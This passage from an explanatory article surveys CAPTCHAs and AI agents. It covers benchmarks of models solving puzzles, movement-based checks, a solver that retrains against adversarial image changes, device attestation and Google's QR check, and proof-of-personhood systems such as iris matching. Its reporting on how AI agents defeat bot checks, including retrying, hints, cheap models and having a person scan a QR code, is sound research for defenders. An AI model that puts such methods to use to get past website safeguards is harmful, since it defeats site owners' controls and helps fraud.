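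GPT-5 often seemed to understand these harder tasks but still got them wrong. In one dice puzzle, it explained the rules correctly and added up the dice panel by panel, but got 92 instead of 69. In another puzzle, its written reasoning followed the route correctly, but the point it gave was more than 700 pixels from the route's end.

Wang and colleagues consider a type of puzzle broken once models average more than 40% on it, because attackers can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then:

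chance of passing within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An AI agent with a 40% success rate per try has a 78% chance of solving a puzzle within three tries, compared with 27% for an agent with a 10% success rate. Eleven of the 18 puzzle types were above the threshold.

Wang and colleagues changed the animal puzzle to show how a website might repair it. The solver had to click within 15 pixels of each of an animal's visible eyes, rather than select the squares that contained the animal. GPT-5's success rate fell from more than 95% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded 23.3% of the time, so with three independent tries it would pass 55% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that people find eyes easily, but they didn't test any people. Someone with a tremor or a small phone might struggle to hit a target that size.

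Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed 27 new kinds of puzzle for *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* around things that AI agents do badly, and tested people on them. In several, a shape can be seen only while it moves against a noisy background, so a single screenshot doesn't reveal it. Others involve dragging the pieces of an animated jigsaw or working out which face of a die ends up on top after it rolls along a path.

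| Puzzles | People who passed | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 18 types from an existing collection | 80–90%, from older studies of paid solvers | 60.7% (GPT-5, best of seven) |
| Wang and colleagues, clicking on animals' eyes | Not tested | 0% (GPT-5) to 23.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Liu and colleagues, 27 new kinds | 98.8% with a computing background, 85.2% without | 5.9% (GPT-5.2, best of six) |

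The gap in the last row is large partly because Liu and colleagues kept a kind of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of the trial puzzles and people passed more than 90%. That is a sensible way to build a defence, but the gap doesn't show that models are bad at new puzzles in general. The study also included only eight people without a computing background. They failed about one puzzle in seven, and a participant aged between 80 and 90 failed one in three.

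Even a 5.9% pass rate would have counted as a break under the 1% threshold that Bursztein and colleagues set in 2011. The cost of an attack depends on the model. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 for about eight passes, or $390 each, which supports Liu and colleagues' reply that attacks would be ruinously expensive. But Gemini 3 Flash passed 3.2% of the 519 puzzles for a total of $6.50, or about 39 cents a pass. Hired people would probably cost even less, since the volunteers with a computing background averaged only 31 seconds per puzzle.

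Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash a written hint for each kind of puzzle. Its overall pass rate doubled to 6.4%, almost entirely because its pass rate on one kind, clicking on red dots as they appear, rose from 15% to 100%. Although another model had written the hints after reading the puzzles' code, including code that an attacker wouldn't normally see, the red-dot result shows that one good hint can be enough to defeat a puzzle that looked safe.

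Even without hints, hard puzzles may not stay hard for long. GPT-5 had solved 10% of Wang and colleagues' puzzles about clicking icons in order. By mid-2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was solving 55.5% of similar puzzles in a different test, and 96.5% when the targets were objects in a photograph. The puzzles and set-up differed, so this is only a rough measure of progress.

### The right answer with the wrong movements

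Those results come from Song, Su and colleagues' (2026) benchmark, *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"). Its simulator has ten kinds of puzzle, including reading distorted text, sliding a piece into a gap and putting swapped tiles back in place. Eight models attempted the puzzles as agents. Each one looked at the page, clicked or dragged something, then looked at what had changed before acting again, for up to 20 minutes per puzzle.

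Song and colleagues then made the task more realistic by surrounding the puzzle with a cluttered web page that included decoy buttons. For eight of the ten kinds of puzzle, they also ran a version that checked how the agent reached its answer. In slider and jigsaw puzzles, the piece had to travel from start to finish without sudden jumps. When an agent clicked a series of targets, its clicks couldn't all land in the same position relative to the targets' centres. Moves on a board had to be legal, and an agent could also fail for repeating the same mistake.

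| Model | Ten kinds, clean page | Ten kinds, cluttered page | Eight kinds, answer only | Same eight, answer and movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

The other three models averaged 9% to 20% on clean pages and at most 2.5% when their movements counted. Four models correctly read every distorted word, the test used in the original CAPTCHA.

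Clutter lowered scores much less than the check on movements did. Claude Opus 4.6 restored the swapped tiles 96.5% of the time when only the answer mattered, but never when its movements were checked too. Some individual scores are noisy. GPT-5.4, for example, did better at slider puzzles on cluttered pages than on clean ones, though decoy buttons shouldn't help any model. But a fall from 88% to 23.8% is too large to be explained by noise.

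Checking how visitors answer, instead of what they answer, would stop many agents for now. But an agent's movements depend partly on the software that turns the model's decisions into clicks and drags, and a developer can improve that software without making the model any better at puzzles. Such a check could therefore become ineffective sooner than one that relies on a puzzle the model can't solve.

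Song and colleagues didn't test people, so it's also unknown how often the movement check would reject honest users. Someone who controls the cursor by voice or keyboard might fail a rule against sudden jumps. Without a false rejection rate, a website can't tell whether the check separates people from agents or just rejects more of both. The 20-minute limit, however, gave the models far more time than the 55 seconds Google's early image puzzles allowed visitors.

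Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those in the table. The scores reflect agents as of the first half of 2026 and probably understate what current ones can do.

Salman and Bicakci tested their own solver on a check in actual use, reCAPTCHA v2, through Google's demonstration page. It passed in all 100 sessions, with a median time of 35 seconds, and solved 87.9% of the puzzles on the first attempt. It had no cookies to suggest that it was a real user, and its cursor moved between targets in straight lines, which people rarely do. The check on the demonstration page evidently didn't reject visitors for moving like a machine, though Google may be stricter on sites with something to protect.

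### A year of altered pictures, in simulation

A defender can also change a photograph's colours slightly, in ways most people wouldn't notice, and this can make an image-recognition program misread it completely. Salman and Bicakci simulated a contest in which the defender did this repeatedly.

Their solver has two parts. A fast detector, the one that Plesner and colleagues published, identifies most pictures in about 4 milliseconds. When it is unsure, a general vision-language model takes over, which needs more than 50 times as long. The general model's answers then serve as training examples for the detector, so the detector can learn from the puzzles it fails. After roughly two puzzles' worth of taxis, which it had never been able to recognise, it identified 96% of new taxi pictures. Boats vary much more, and there it reached only 48%. (Each test used just five pictures, repeated with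 different selections, and learning a new object made the detector somewhat worse at the old ones.)

The defender's first set of altered pictures cut the detector's accuracy from 83% to zero. The general model's accuracy fell only from 79% to 75%, because the defender had designed the changes specifically to fool the detector. The general model could therefore keep labelling pictures to train the detector.

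The full contest had 12 rounds, each representing a month. In every round the defender trained a copy of the solver's detector, worked out new alterations that fooled the copy, and used them on the solver. The solver then retrained on the altered pictures. Salman and Bicakci repeated the contest with four versions of the solver, which differed in two ways. The first was whether the labels were perfect or came from the general model, which was right about 70% of the time. The second was whether the defender could reproduce the exact order in which the detector saw its training pictures, which makes the copy closer.

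| Labels | Defender knew the training order? | Average accuracy before retraining | Average accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| Perfect | No | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| From the general model | Yes | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| From the general model | No | 58.9% | 62.3% |

In some months the attack cut accuracy to near zero, but the solver recovered every time. Surprisingly, the general model's labels were about as good as perfect ones. Its labeling mistakes made the detector less like the defender's copy, so alterations that fooled the copy were less likely to fool the detector.

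The solver recovered only partly. After retraining, it got 60% to 64% of the altered pictures right, about 20 points below where the detector had started, so the defender's monthly effort did have a lasting effect. These scores are for naming the object in a single picture, which isn't the same as passing a puzzle with nine of them.

The simulated defender had no information about the solver's general model and never aimed its alterations at it. It also couldn't switch to another kind of puzzle, limit attempts or block suspicious browsers, as real websites can. The solver always had enough altered pictures to learn from, and the simulation left out what either side would have spent. The simulation is good evidence that a program that fails one month may pass the next, but it can't show who would win a real contest or how long each change would stop a real solver.

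### Vendors test the detectors

Some checks, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3, try to detect agents without setting a puzzle. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* claims that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents that use real browsers, and illustrates this with a test of OpenAI's Operator.

Roundtable sells a rival detector, so it benefits if Google's does badly, and a test with one agent is weak evidence about others. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, also by Roundtable, compared five products, including Roundtable's own, reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, and found significant differences in how well they detected modern bots and agents. The same conflict of interest applies, since Roundtable was ranking its own product against its competitors'.

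The puzzle vendor hCaptcha (2026) said in February that its puzzles are "highly effective" against bots and agents, citing its data on recent attacks. It also argues that puzzles slow attackers down and raise their costs, which is similar to what Motoyama and colleagues concluded in 2010. This argument doesn't depend on hCaptcha's data and could hold even for a puzzle that agents can solve.

### When the customer sends a program

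A detector that caught every AI agent would also stop some that were working for customers, because people use agents to shop and book travel.

For most of the web's history, asking whether a visitor was a person was a good way to find out whether the visitor was welcome. Search engines sent honest programs, but shoppers didn't. Now the two questions can have different answers:

| | Person | Program |
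|---|---|---|
| Welcome | A fan buying a concert ticket | An agent buying one ticket for that fan |
| Unwelcome | A worker solving CAPTCHAs for a ticket tout | The tout's program buying 400 tickets |

A perfect test for humans would separate people from programs, but a ticket seller needs to separate welcome visitors from unwelcome ones. Human relay had already introduced unwelcome people. Welcome programs are newer, and they make it more expensive to block all programs. A shop can do so and hardly notice if one program in a hundred is acting for a customer, but it loses sales if one in three is.

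Nobody knows how close websites are to that point. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports figures from the security company Human Security showing that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025. Traffic from agents grew much faster but remained a tiny share of the total. These figures probably miss some agents. Detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026), so they may miss an agent that passes for a person.

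Some companies have launched tools that let agents use their services through typed commands instead of web pages made for people. Fortune lists Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among them. About a quarter of developers design their programming interfaces mainly for agents. More than half of them also worry about agents getting in without permission, so giving agents separate access doesn't remove the need for a check.

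Companies that sell and review bot detection have started to ask different questions. HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026) describes the task as telling legitimate automation from malicious. Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over* says businesses increasingly want to know what an agent is trying to do and which customer it acts for.

Neither a puzzle nor a record of mouse movements can show whom an agent is working for. The same software, clicking in the same way, can buy one ticket for a fan or the four-hundredth for a tout. To tell these purchases apart, the seller has to know who the customer is and how many tickets that person already has. The old CAPTCHA didn't require a name, but a website that admits agents may need the customer's account, or a signed identity for the agent, before it can decide whether to allow a request. Google's check instead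 requires the visitor to scan a QR code with a phone.

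## 2022 to 2026: vouching for the device instead of the person

In device attestation, a phone or computer uses a secret number locked inside it to sign a statement about its own hardware and software. The check doesn't depend on how well the visitor sees, speaks or moves a cursor. A better AI model can read harder letters and clone a voice from less speech, but it can't guess the secret number in someone else's phone. An AI that broke the underlying cryptography could forge the statements, but that is much harder than passing an image recognition test.

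### From a sealed key to a signed statement

On Android, according to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, the process works roughly like this:

1. A protected area of the phone's hardware holds a secret key. The phone's other software can ask this area to sign something, but can't read the key.
2. When an app needs a statement, the protected area creates a new key and signs a certificate for it. The certificate records, among other things, whether the phone started up with verified software.
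3. Another certificate vouches for the key that signed the first one, and so on up a chain that ends at a root key belonging to Google.
4. The app sends the whole chain to a server, which checks every signature and looks up each certificate on Google's list of revoked ones. The phone mustn't do this itself, because an attacker who had tampered with its software could make it approve anything.

A valid chain shows that the new key sits in hardware Google believes to be secure and that the certificate describes the key correctly, but not that anyone is holding the phone. A phone in a rack of two hundred, with a program controlling its screen, can produce the same valid statement as one in a person's hand.

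The secret keys sometimes leak, and an attacker who has one can sign false statements. Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days, but may take longer if revoking it would affect many phones. On newer phones, the protected hardware generates the key, so the factory doesn't install it. Google sends only the certificates over the internet and can revoke a single phone's key if it has to.

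### Apple's tokens and the blind signature

In June 2022 Apple announced Private Access Tokens, which let owners of recent iPhones, iPads and Macs skip some CAPTCHAs. They are based on Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard in 2024.

To check a visitor, a website requests a token from the browser. The device sends a request to Apple, which checks the device's attestation and the owner's Apple account. Apple passes approved requests to an issuer, a second company such as Cloudflare, which signs the token. The device then gives the token to the website, usually without the visitor noticing.

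Apple knows which device asked for a token, but not which website it is visiting. The token shows the website only that Apple approved some device. If the issuer could later recognise a token it had signed, it and Apple could compare records with the website and trace the visitor. Blind signatures prevent this by letting the issuer sign a token without seeing it, a bit like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the page inside.

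In the common RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power *d* and keeping the remainder after division by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, which gives back the original number. The device picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer a disguised version:

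disguised token = *m* × *r*ᵉ (mod *N*)

Signing this gives *m*ᵈ × *r*. The device divides by *r*, which leaves *m*ᵈ, an ordinary signature on the token. For example, if *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, the token *m* is 5 and the random number *r* is 2, the device sends 7, gets back 28 and halves it to 14. The website receives 5 and 14, and can check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, which could equally have come from a different token with a different random number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Personhood credentials use related cryptography to vouch for people instead of devices.

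The mathematics doesn't hide timing. If a phone requests a token and a website receives one a second later, companies that pooled their logs could make a good guess that the two events involve the same phone. But they would have to collude to do it, which an ordinary attestation doesn't require.

A visitor without an Apple device gets whatever check the website used before. Few websites could do without these visitors, which may be why the tokens caused relatively little protest.

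### The proposal that Google withdrew

In 2023, Google proposed adding Web Environment Integrity to web standards. A website would ask the browser for a signed statement about the visitor's device and software, and could then decide how to treat the visitor. Google's engineers said they wanted to give websites the kind of assurance that apps already had.

In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, Doctorow (2026) restates the main objections. A browser is supposed to act for its user, who can tell it to block pop-ups or trackers. If website operators can demand a statement about the user's software that the user can't alter, they can refuse to serve anyone whose software they dislike, including people who block ads. Some people with photosensitive epilepsy or poor vision also rely on add-ons that change how pages look.

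Google had said the proposal was not meant to interfere with browser extensions. Its engineers were also considering a safeguard called a holdback, in which the browser would withhold the statement in a small share of cases. A website that insisted on a statement would then lose some ordinary visitors, so it would need another way to let people in. But the holdback would protect users only as long as Google, which made the browser, kept it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, and Google dropped it that November.

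### A QR code and an approved phone

The QR code that Google launched in April 2026 needs no new web standard. It is part of Google Cloud Fraud Defense, a package that now includes reCAPTCHA. A website sets rules, such as showing a challenge to any visitor who scores below 0.5. The challenge is a picture puzzle by default. A site that wants to use the QR code instead must email Google and ask to join an allowlist, according to Google's *Configure challenge policies*.

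The visitor scans the code with a phone, which runs the verification in its protected area. An Android user presses "Confirm verification" and then "Done", while on an iPhone a small app opens without a full installation. If the visitor is browsing on a phone, a button replaces the code.

An Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play services, a software layer that Google licenses to phone makers. For iPhones, Google's support page lists iOS 15 as sufficient, but its technical documentation lists iOS 16 as the requirement. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), an archived copy shows that the Play services requirement was already in place in October 2025, six months before the launch. In March 2026, the support page listed no alternative for people without a suitable phone. By late July, Google had added a note that called the check experimental and pointed to the visual and audio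 puzzles. The complaints had begun in May, but they may not have prompted the note.

Google's *Fraud Defense release notes* for 24 July list the QR code as a preview, meaning it isn't yet in general release. Google doesn't appear to have changed that status by early December.

Google presents the QR code as a response to better attacks. According to its documentation, automation and "click farms" can sometimes get past visual and audio challenges. *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* (Roy, 2026) links the move away from traditional CAPTCHAs to advances in computer vision. The puzzles had indeed stopped working well, so this is a clearer case of AI driving escalation than the voiceprint was.

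Google also sells websites a way to identify AI agents by cryptographic signatures and set different rules for each, according to heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles*. One of Google's sample rules lets an agent called "google-agent" skip the challenge. A site could exempt a rival's agent in the same way, but the example shows how much influence Google could have over which programs get in.

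A visitor without an approved phone can press a button to get a visual or audio puzzle instead of the QR code. An attacker's program can do the same, and programs such as Salman and Bicakci's can already solve those puzzles. Google may give suspicious visitors harder puzzles or limit their attempts. If it doesn't, the QR code adds little protection. Removing the puzzles would make the check stronger, but it would also shut out everyone without an approved phone.

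### Who gets locked out

GrapheneOS is a privacy-focused version of Android that replaces the original system on Google's Pixel phones and comes without Play services. Android Authority reported in May 2026 that phones like this fail the QR check by default. GrapheneOS phones could pass that month if their owners installed Play services in a sandbox, which limits what Google's software can do. This contradicts Kushnir (2026), who claims in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, written for a competing CAPTCHA company, that the phones fail even with sandboxed Play services. Google therefore probably wasn't requiring an approved operating system in May, although it could start to.

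Android apps show what happens when companies do insist. Many use Google's Play Integrity service, which turns attestation into one of three verdicts. Google tightened the rules for newer phones in May 2025 and estimated the effect in Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*:

| Verdict | What a phone with Android 13 or later needs | Estimated fall in phones getting the verdict |
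|---|---|---|
| Basic | To be a physical Android device with key attestation; modified software is allowed | 0.4% |
| Device | Locked start-up software and a system that Google has certified | 0.4% |
| Strong | The same, plus security updates from the past year | 14.5% |

GrapheneOS can't get the "device" verdict, however secure it is, because Google hasn't certified it. Google Wallet doesn't allow contactless payments on phones with uncertified systems. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that users in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America have other ways to pay by phone, but that those in North America, about 35% of GrapheneOS users, have few. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that many people with independent systems couldn't use their banking apps.

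Lockouts also affect apps that have little to do with payments. In 2026, Volkswagen told GrapheneOS users that the app that controls their cars didn't support their operating system, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Users have also complained that the European Union's digital identity wallet and age-verification apps require phones approved by Google or Apple.

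Google replies that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone. It gives developers a verdict and lets them decide what to do, and Google suggests asking less trusted phones for further proof instead of refusing them. That is a fair answer about Volkswagen, but not about Google Wallet, because Google develops Wallet and decides how it uses the verdict.

The security argument for the lockouts is weaker than it looks. A phone with Android 12 or older can get even the strong verdict without recent security updates. A newer phone needs them for the strong verdict, but not for the "device" verdict. GrapheneOS's developers say their own system is far more secure than those Google permits, but the objection holds even if they are wrong. A check that accepts a phone with years of unfixed flaws isn't mainly a test of security, though it does test whether the software is a known, unmodified version, which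 helps to stop cheating.

Apps could get that assurance without excluding GrapheneOS. In its guide, GrapheneOS asks developers to use Android's own attestation directly and accept a published list of GrapheneOS keys, so that the server can verify that the phone is running an official GrapheneOS release. Developers would have to maintain a list for every independent system they want to accept, and this method wouldn't help systems that usually run with unlocked start-up software, such as LineageOS. Several European companies have proposed another option, Unified Attestation, but GrapheneOS called for a boycott because the scheme would give phone companies the power that Google has now.

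By Google's estimate, the 2025 change affected far more phones by requiring recent updates than by requiring certified software. Owners of older or cheaper phones that no longer get updates may therefore lose more from strict attestation than the relatively few people who install an independent operating system. The QR check requires a smartphone but not recent security updates.

Holwerda (2026), in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, objects to depending on two companies at all. Holwerda wants the law to treat payment services, government identity services and popular messaging platforms as vital infrastructure, and to make them document how other people's software can connect to them. This would help someone whose bank rejects their phone, but it wouldn't by itself help someone facing a QR code on an ordinary website.

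So far, the documented lockouts have come from apps, and there are still alternatives to the QR check. One of the main objections to the 2023 proposal doesn't apply to the QR check, though Doctorow calls it "every bit as bad". On a desktop computer, the check tests the phone, not the browser, so it gives websites no new way to detect ad blockers. For the same reason, it can't show what is controlling the browser. An AI agent could fill in a form and then ask its owner, or a paid stranger, to scan the code.

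### No face, no puzzle

The best argument for attestation is that it doesn't require people to record their bodies. Google's hand-gesture check requires a video. Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human* (2026) reports that the stock photo that beat this check was an injection attack using virtual-camera software. A phone's signature exposes less than a video, is harder to fake, and becomes useless to a thief once Google revokes the key.

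Google also argues that most people never see a challenge. Zhen promises that Fraud Defense will be invisible to most users, but gives no percentage. Even if this is true, those people avoid the challenge because of their background score, much as they did under reCAPTCHA v3, and not because of attestation. With Apple's tokens, attestation does replace the puzzle. Visitors with low scores get the QR code. They probably include a disproportionate number of people who block tracking and clear their cookies, who are also more likely than most to own a phone without Google's software.

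Zhen also reports that the platform reduced account takeovers by an average of 51%. This figure measures the benefit of combining risk signals from log-in to payment, so it doesn't isolate the QR code's contribution.

### What Google could record

Kushnir warns that every completed check tells Google which phone visited which website and when. In its guide to the challenges, Google doesn't say what identifier, if any, the phone sends, and it doesn't describe a blinding step like the one in Apple's tokens. Google issues the certificates for newer phones' keys and also runs the check on the website, so it is well placed to connect a phone with a visit. Since April it has promised to use reCAPTCHA data only on each website's instructions. That limits what Google may do with a record of visits, but such a record could still exist.

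Scanning the code with a phone also creates a possible link between a person's desktop browsing and their Google account, which the old puzzles did not. Someone who keeps Google's cookies off their desktop browser might have to use a phone that is signed in to their account, and they can't verify whether Google connects the two records.

Once people are used to scanning codes to open websites, criminals could also exploit the habit. People may scan a fraudster's code just as readily, and few could tell it from a legitimate one.

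### What a farm of phones would cost

An attacker who can't fake an approved phone can buy one. Critics often put the price at about $30, but Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*, from another competitor, traces that figure to a single commenter on the discussion site Hacker News. Nobody seems to have published data on how many phones attackers use against the QR check or how well the tactic works.

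The arithmetic depends less on the price of a phone than on how often Google will accept the same one. Suppose a phone costs $30 and lasts a year, and ignore electricity and labour:

| Checks accepted from each phone per day | Cost per thousand checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | $82 |
| 10 | $8.20 |
| 100 | $0.82 |

Human solving services charged $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles in 2010, and the AI solver Halligan cost about $24 per thousand. A farm of phones could be cheaper than either if there were no daily limit on checks per phone, and Google would be far from its goal of making automated fraud "economically unviable". If each phone were limited to one check a day, spam would rarely be profitable, but stealing an account worth hundreds of dollars still would be. Google hasn't said what limit it applies. A strict limit would also block honest people who get several challenges in a day.

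No one can enforce a limit without recognising a phone when it comes back. Apple can count a device's requests for tokens without learning which websites they are for, and it told developers in 2022 that such limits would help it spot farms. Google could keep devices and websites separate in a similar way for its QR code, but it would then know less about each visit.

Even a perfect limit would count phones rather than people. A ticket tout with forty approved phones could pass as forty customers, and a couple sharing one phone would count as one visitor.

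## 2017 to 2026: proving that each account is a different person

To stop the tout with forty phones, a service must check that each account belongs to a different person, which is harder than checking that a visitor is human. It can check that a visitor is human by examining that visitor alone, but to find out whether the visitor already has an account, it must compare them with every account holder or set a task that each person can complete only once.

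The standard argument comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which named the attack in which one participant poses as many. The paper considers a network of computers that know each other only through messages. Without a trusted agency to vouch for newcomers, a computer can test them itself or rely on others it has already accepted. Douceur proved that either method can accept several identities from the same computer.

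If each newcomer has to solve a hard computing puzzle, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members. Unless everyone has to solve the puzzle at the same time, the attacker can also use the same computer to pass repeatedly under different names, without limit.

Vouching fails in a similar way. If ten members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets ten false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with a single weak computer can gain false identities if members don't all test newcomers at the same time. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can pose as a different newcomer to each group of ten and gain 100 identities.

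Douceur concluded that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, except under conditions that large computer networks can't meet. One of these conditions is that all members have nearly equal resources. People come closer to meeting it than computers do, because even someone rich enough to own a warehouse of servers has only one body. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that a central authority still has to make sure each member gets exactly one identity, and Douceur didn't explain how.

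Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. Systems that try to provide it rely on gatherings, vouching, government documents or physical traits.

### One place at a time

In 2008 the computer scientists Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties". People would gather in many towns at the same time, and each would leave with one anonymous token. Nobody could collect two tokens, because nobody can attend two parties at once. Maria Borge, Ford and colleagues applied the idea to cryptocurrencies in 2017 and called it proof of personhood.

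The parties meet Douceur's demand for simultaneous tests without requiring a name, a document or a scan. But people have to attend repeatedly, which is hard for anyone who is ill or works shifts. The organisers of one party could also hand out extra tokens, so the other parties need a way to check on them.

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, moved the gathering online. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how it worked. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same hour and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed the same photographs in two orders, only one of which made a story. An unusually quick person might finish two sets of six puzzles in two minutes, or very rarely three, which is Douceur's problem of unequal resources on a small scale.

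No program managed to create fake accounts during the period Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, up to May 2022. The puzzles would probably be less effective against today's vision-language models.

### Friends and governments

In other systems, existing members vouch for new ones. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues review several in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) and argue that claims signed by trusted third parties don't create any new source of legitimacy. Douceur's result about vouching applies to these networks, since a few dishonest members can admit many fake accounts. SybilGuard, a 2006 design, limits the damage by analyzing the pattern of friendships. An attacker can link fake accounts to each other freely but needs real people to befriend them, so a large group of fakes has suspiciously few links to everyone else. SybilGuard can miss a small group of fakes, because it can look just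 like a circle of friends.

Vouching has also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, one such system, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, according to Adler and colleagues.

Governments have already registered most of their citizens, and a service could use those records. A 2024 regulation requires each EU country to offer residents a free digital wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds an official identity record, which must be unique within that country. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using this record to give people anonymous proof of personhood. The wallet would show the record to an issuer, which would give the person a fixed number of tokens for a set period. The issuer would use blind signatures like those used for Apple's tokens.

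This would show that a person vouches for each visitor, but the wallets don't yet guarantee a different person each time. The issuer would count tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates. The current design lets people delete that pseudonym and get another, as Porcelli acknowledges, and lets one phone hold several wallets. The EU has kept a limit on pseudonyms as a requirement, but the design doesn't support it. Someone registered in two countries might also be able to count twice, because records are unique only within one country.

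India used biometrics as well as documents. Its Aadhaar project has recorded the iris codes and fingerprints of over a billion people, according to *Biometrics*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering.

### Comparing a newcomer with everyone enrolled

When a phone checks its owner's face, it makes one comparison. A system that enforces one account per person has to compare each newcomer with everyone it has enrolled, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f*, and *N* people have enrolled, then:

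chance of wrongly matching a newcomer = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

If the system makes one error in a billion comparisons, it has about a 2% chance of wrongly turning away a new person when 20 million people are enrolled, and a 63% chance when a billion are. By the time it had enrolled 20 million people, it would have wrongly turned away about 200,000.

Face recognition is far less accurate than this in ordinary use. A program that only just met NIST's limit of one wrong match in 10,000 would wrongly match each newcomer to about 2,000 of 20 million people already enrolled. Even at one in a million, there would be about 20 wrong matches, so almost nobody new could enrol.

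The iris does much better. Software turns the pattern of the iris into a string of ones and zeros, called an iris code, and measures the share of digits that differ between two codes. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their digits, as two series of coin tosses would, and very rarely differ in less than a third. John Daugman, who developed the method, gives the odds in *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*. The last two columns apply the formula above to those odds.

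| Codes match if at most this share of digits differs | Chance that two different irises match | Newcomers wrongly matched, 20 million enrolled | Newcomers wrongly matched, 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 4 million | 99% | Nearly all |
| 32% | 1 in 26 million | 54% | Nearly all |
| 31% | 1 in 185 million | 10% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1.3% | 49% |
| 29% | 1 in 13 billion | 0.15% | 7% |

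Tightening the threshold by one percentage point cuts false matches by a factor of six to nine, so small adjustments can offset the additional false matches that come with a larger system. Daugman reports that the United Arab Emirates made three billion comparisons a day without a false match. These odds are for Daugman's method and may differ for other iris software.

A stricter threshold reduces wrong matches but causes more missed ones. At a login, a wrong match lets an impostor in. At enrolment, a wrong match shuts out an honest newcomer, and a missed match lets someone enrol twice. In a 2013 evaluation, NIST found that some programs could search 1.6 million people in under a second and miss fewer than 1.5% of those already enrolled. Using both eyes halved the misses. At that lower rate, if 20 million members each tried once to enrol again, up to 150,000 would succeed.

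Honest people also have a harder time recovering from a software error. A customer whose phone rejects her face can try again in better light, but if the software wrongly matches her iris to someone else's, she can only try her other eye.

### The Orb and the divided iris code

World, which began as Worldcoin, applied this arithmetic on the largest scale outside government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarised World's reasoning in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023): AI might take many people's jobs and make it almost impossible to tell who is human, so World would verify people and pay them a basic income.

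Phone cameras don't capture the iris in enough detail for accurate matching, so World's developers spent three years building their own device, the Orb, as Biometric Update reports. The Orb is a metal sphere that photographs a person's face and irises and produces an iris code. It also has sensors meant to detect fakes. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person gets a World ID, which consists mainly of a secret number on their phone.

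World gives each person a signed copy of the photographs to keep on their phone. The iris codes can't be kept only on phones, because World has to compare each newcomer's code with the existing ones. It stored whole codes at first, and in 2024 it began splitting each one into shares held by separate organisations.

For example, suppose one number in a code is 7. You pick a random number below 100, say 52, and give it to one organisation. You give the other 55, so that the shares add up to 107, which leaves 7 after dropping the hundreds. Neither share on its own reveals anything about the 7. You then split a 3 into 81 and 22 in the same way. The first organisation adds its shares to get 133 and keeps 33, and the second gets 77. Together these make 110, which leaves 10, the sum of 7 and 3. The organisations have added two numbers that neither has seen. Comparing iris codes also takes multiplication,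 which needs a more elaborate method, but the organisations can still learn whether two codes match without seeing either one.

Checking for duplicates requires some record of everyone enrolled. World's system splits that record among several organisations, which would have to collude, or lose their data to the same thief, before anyone could read it. Jeff John Roberts reports in Fortune's newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) that the system "does not create a central database of individuals", which is true in the sense that no single company holds readable codes.

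### Proving membership without giving a name

A World ID owner's phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the owner had to show the same number to every website, that number could be used to track them.

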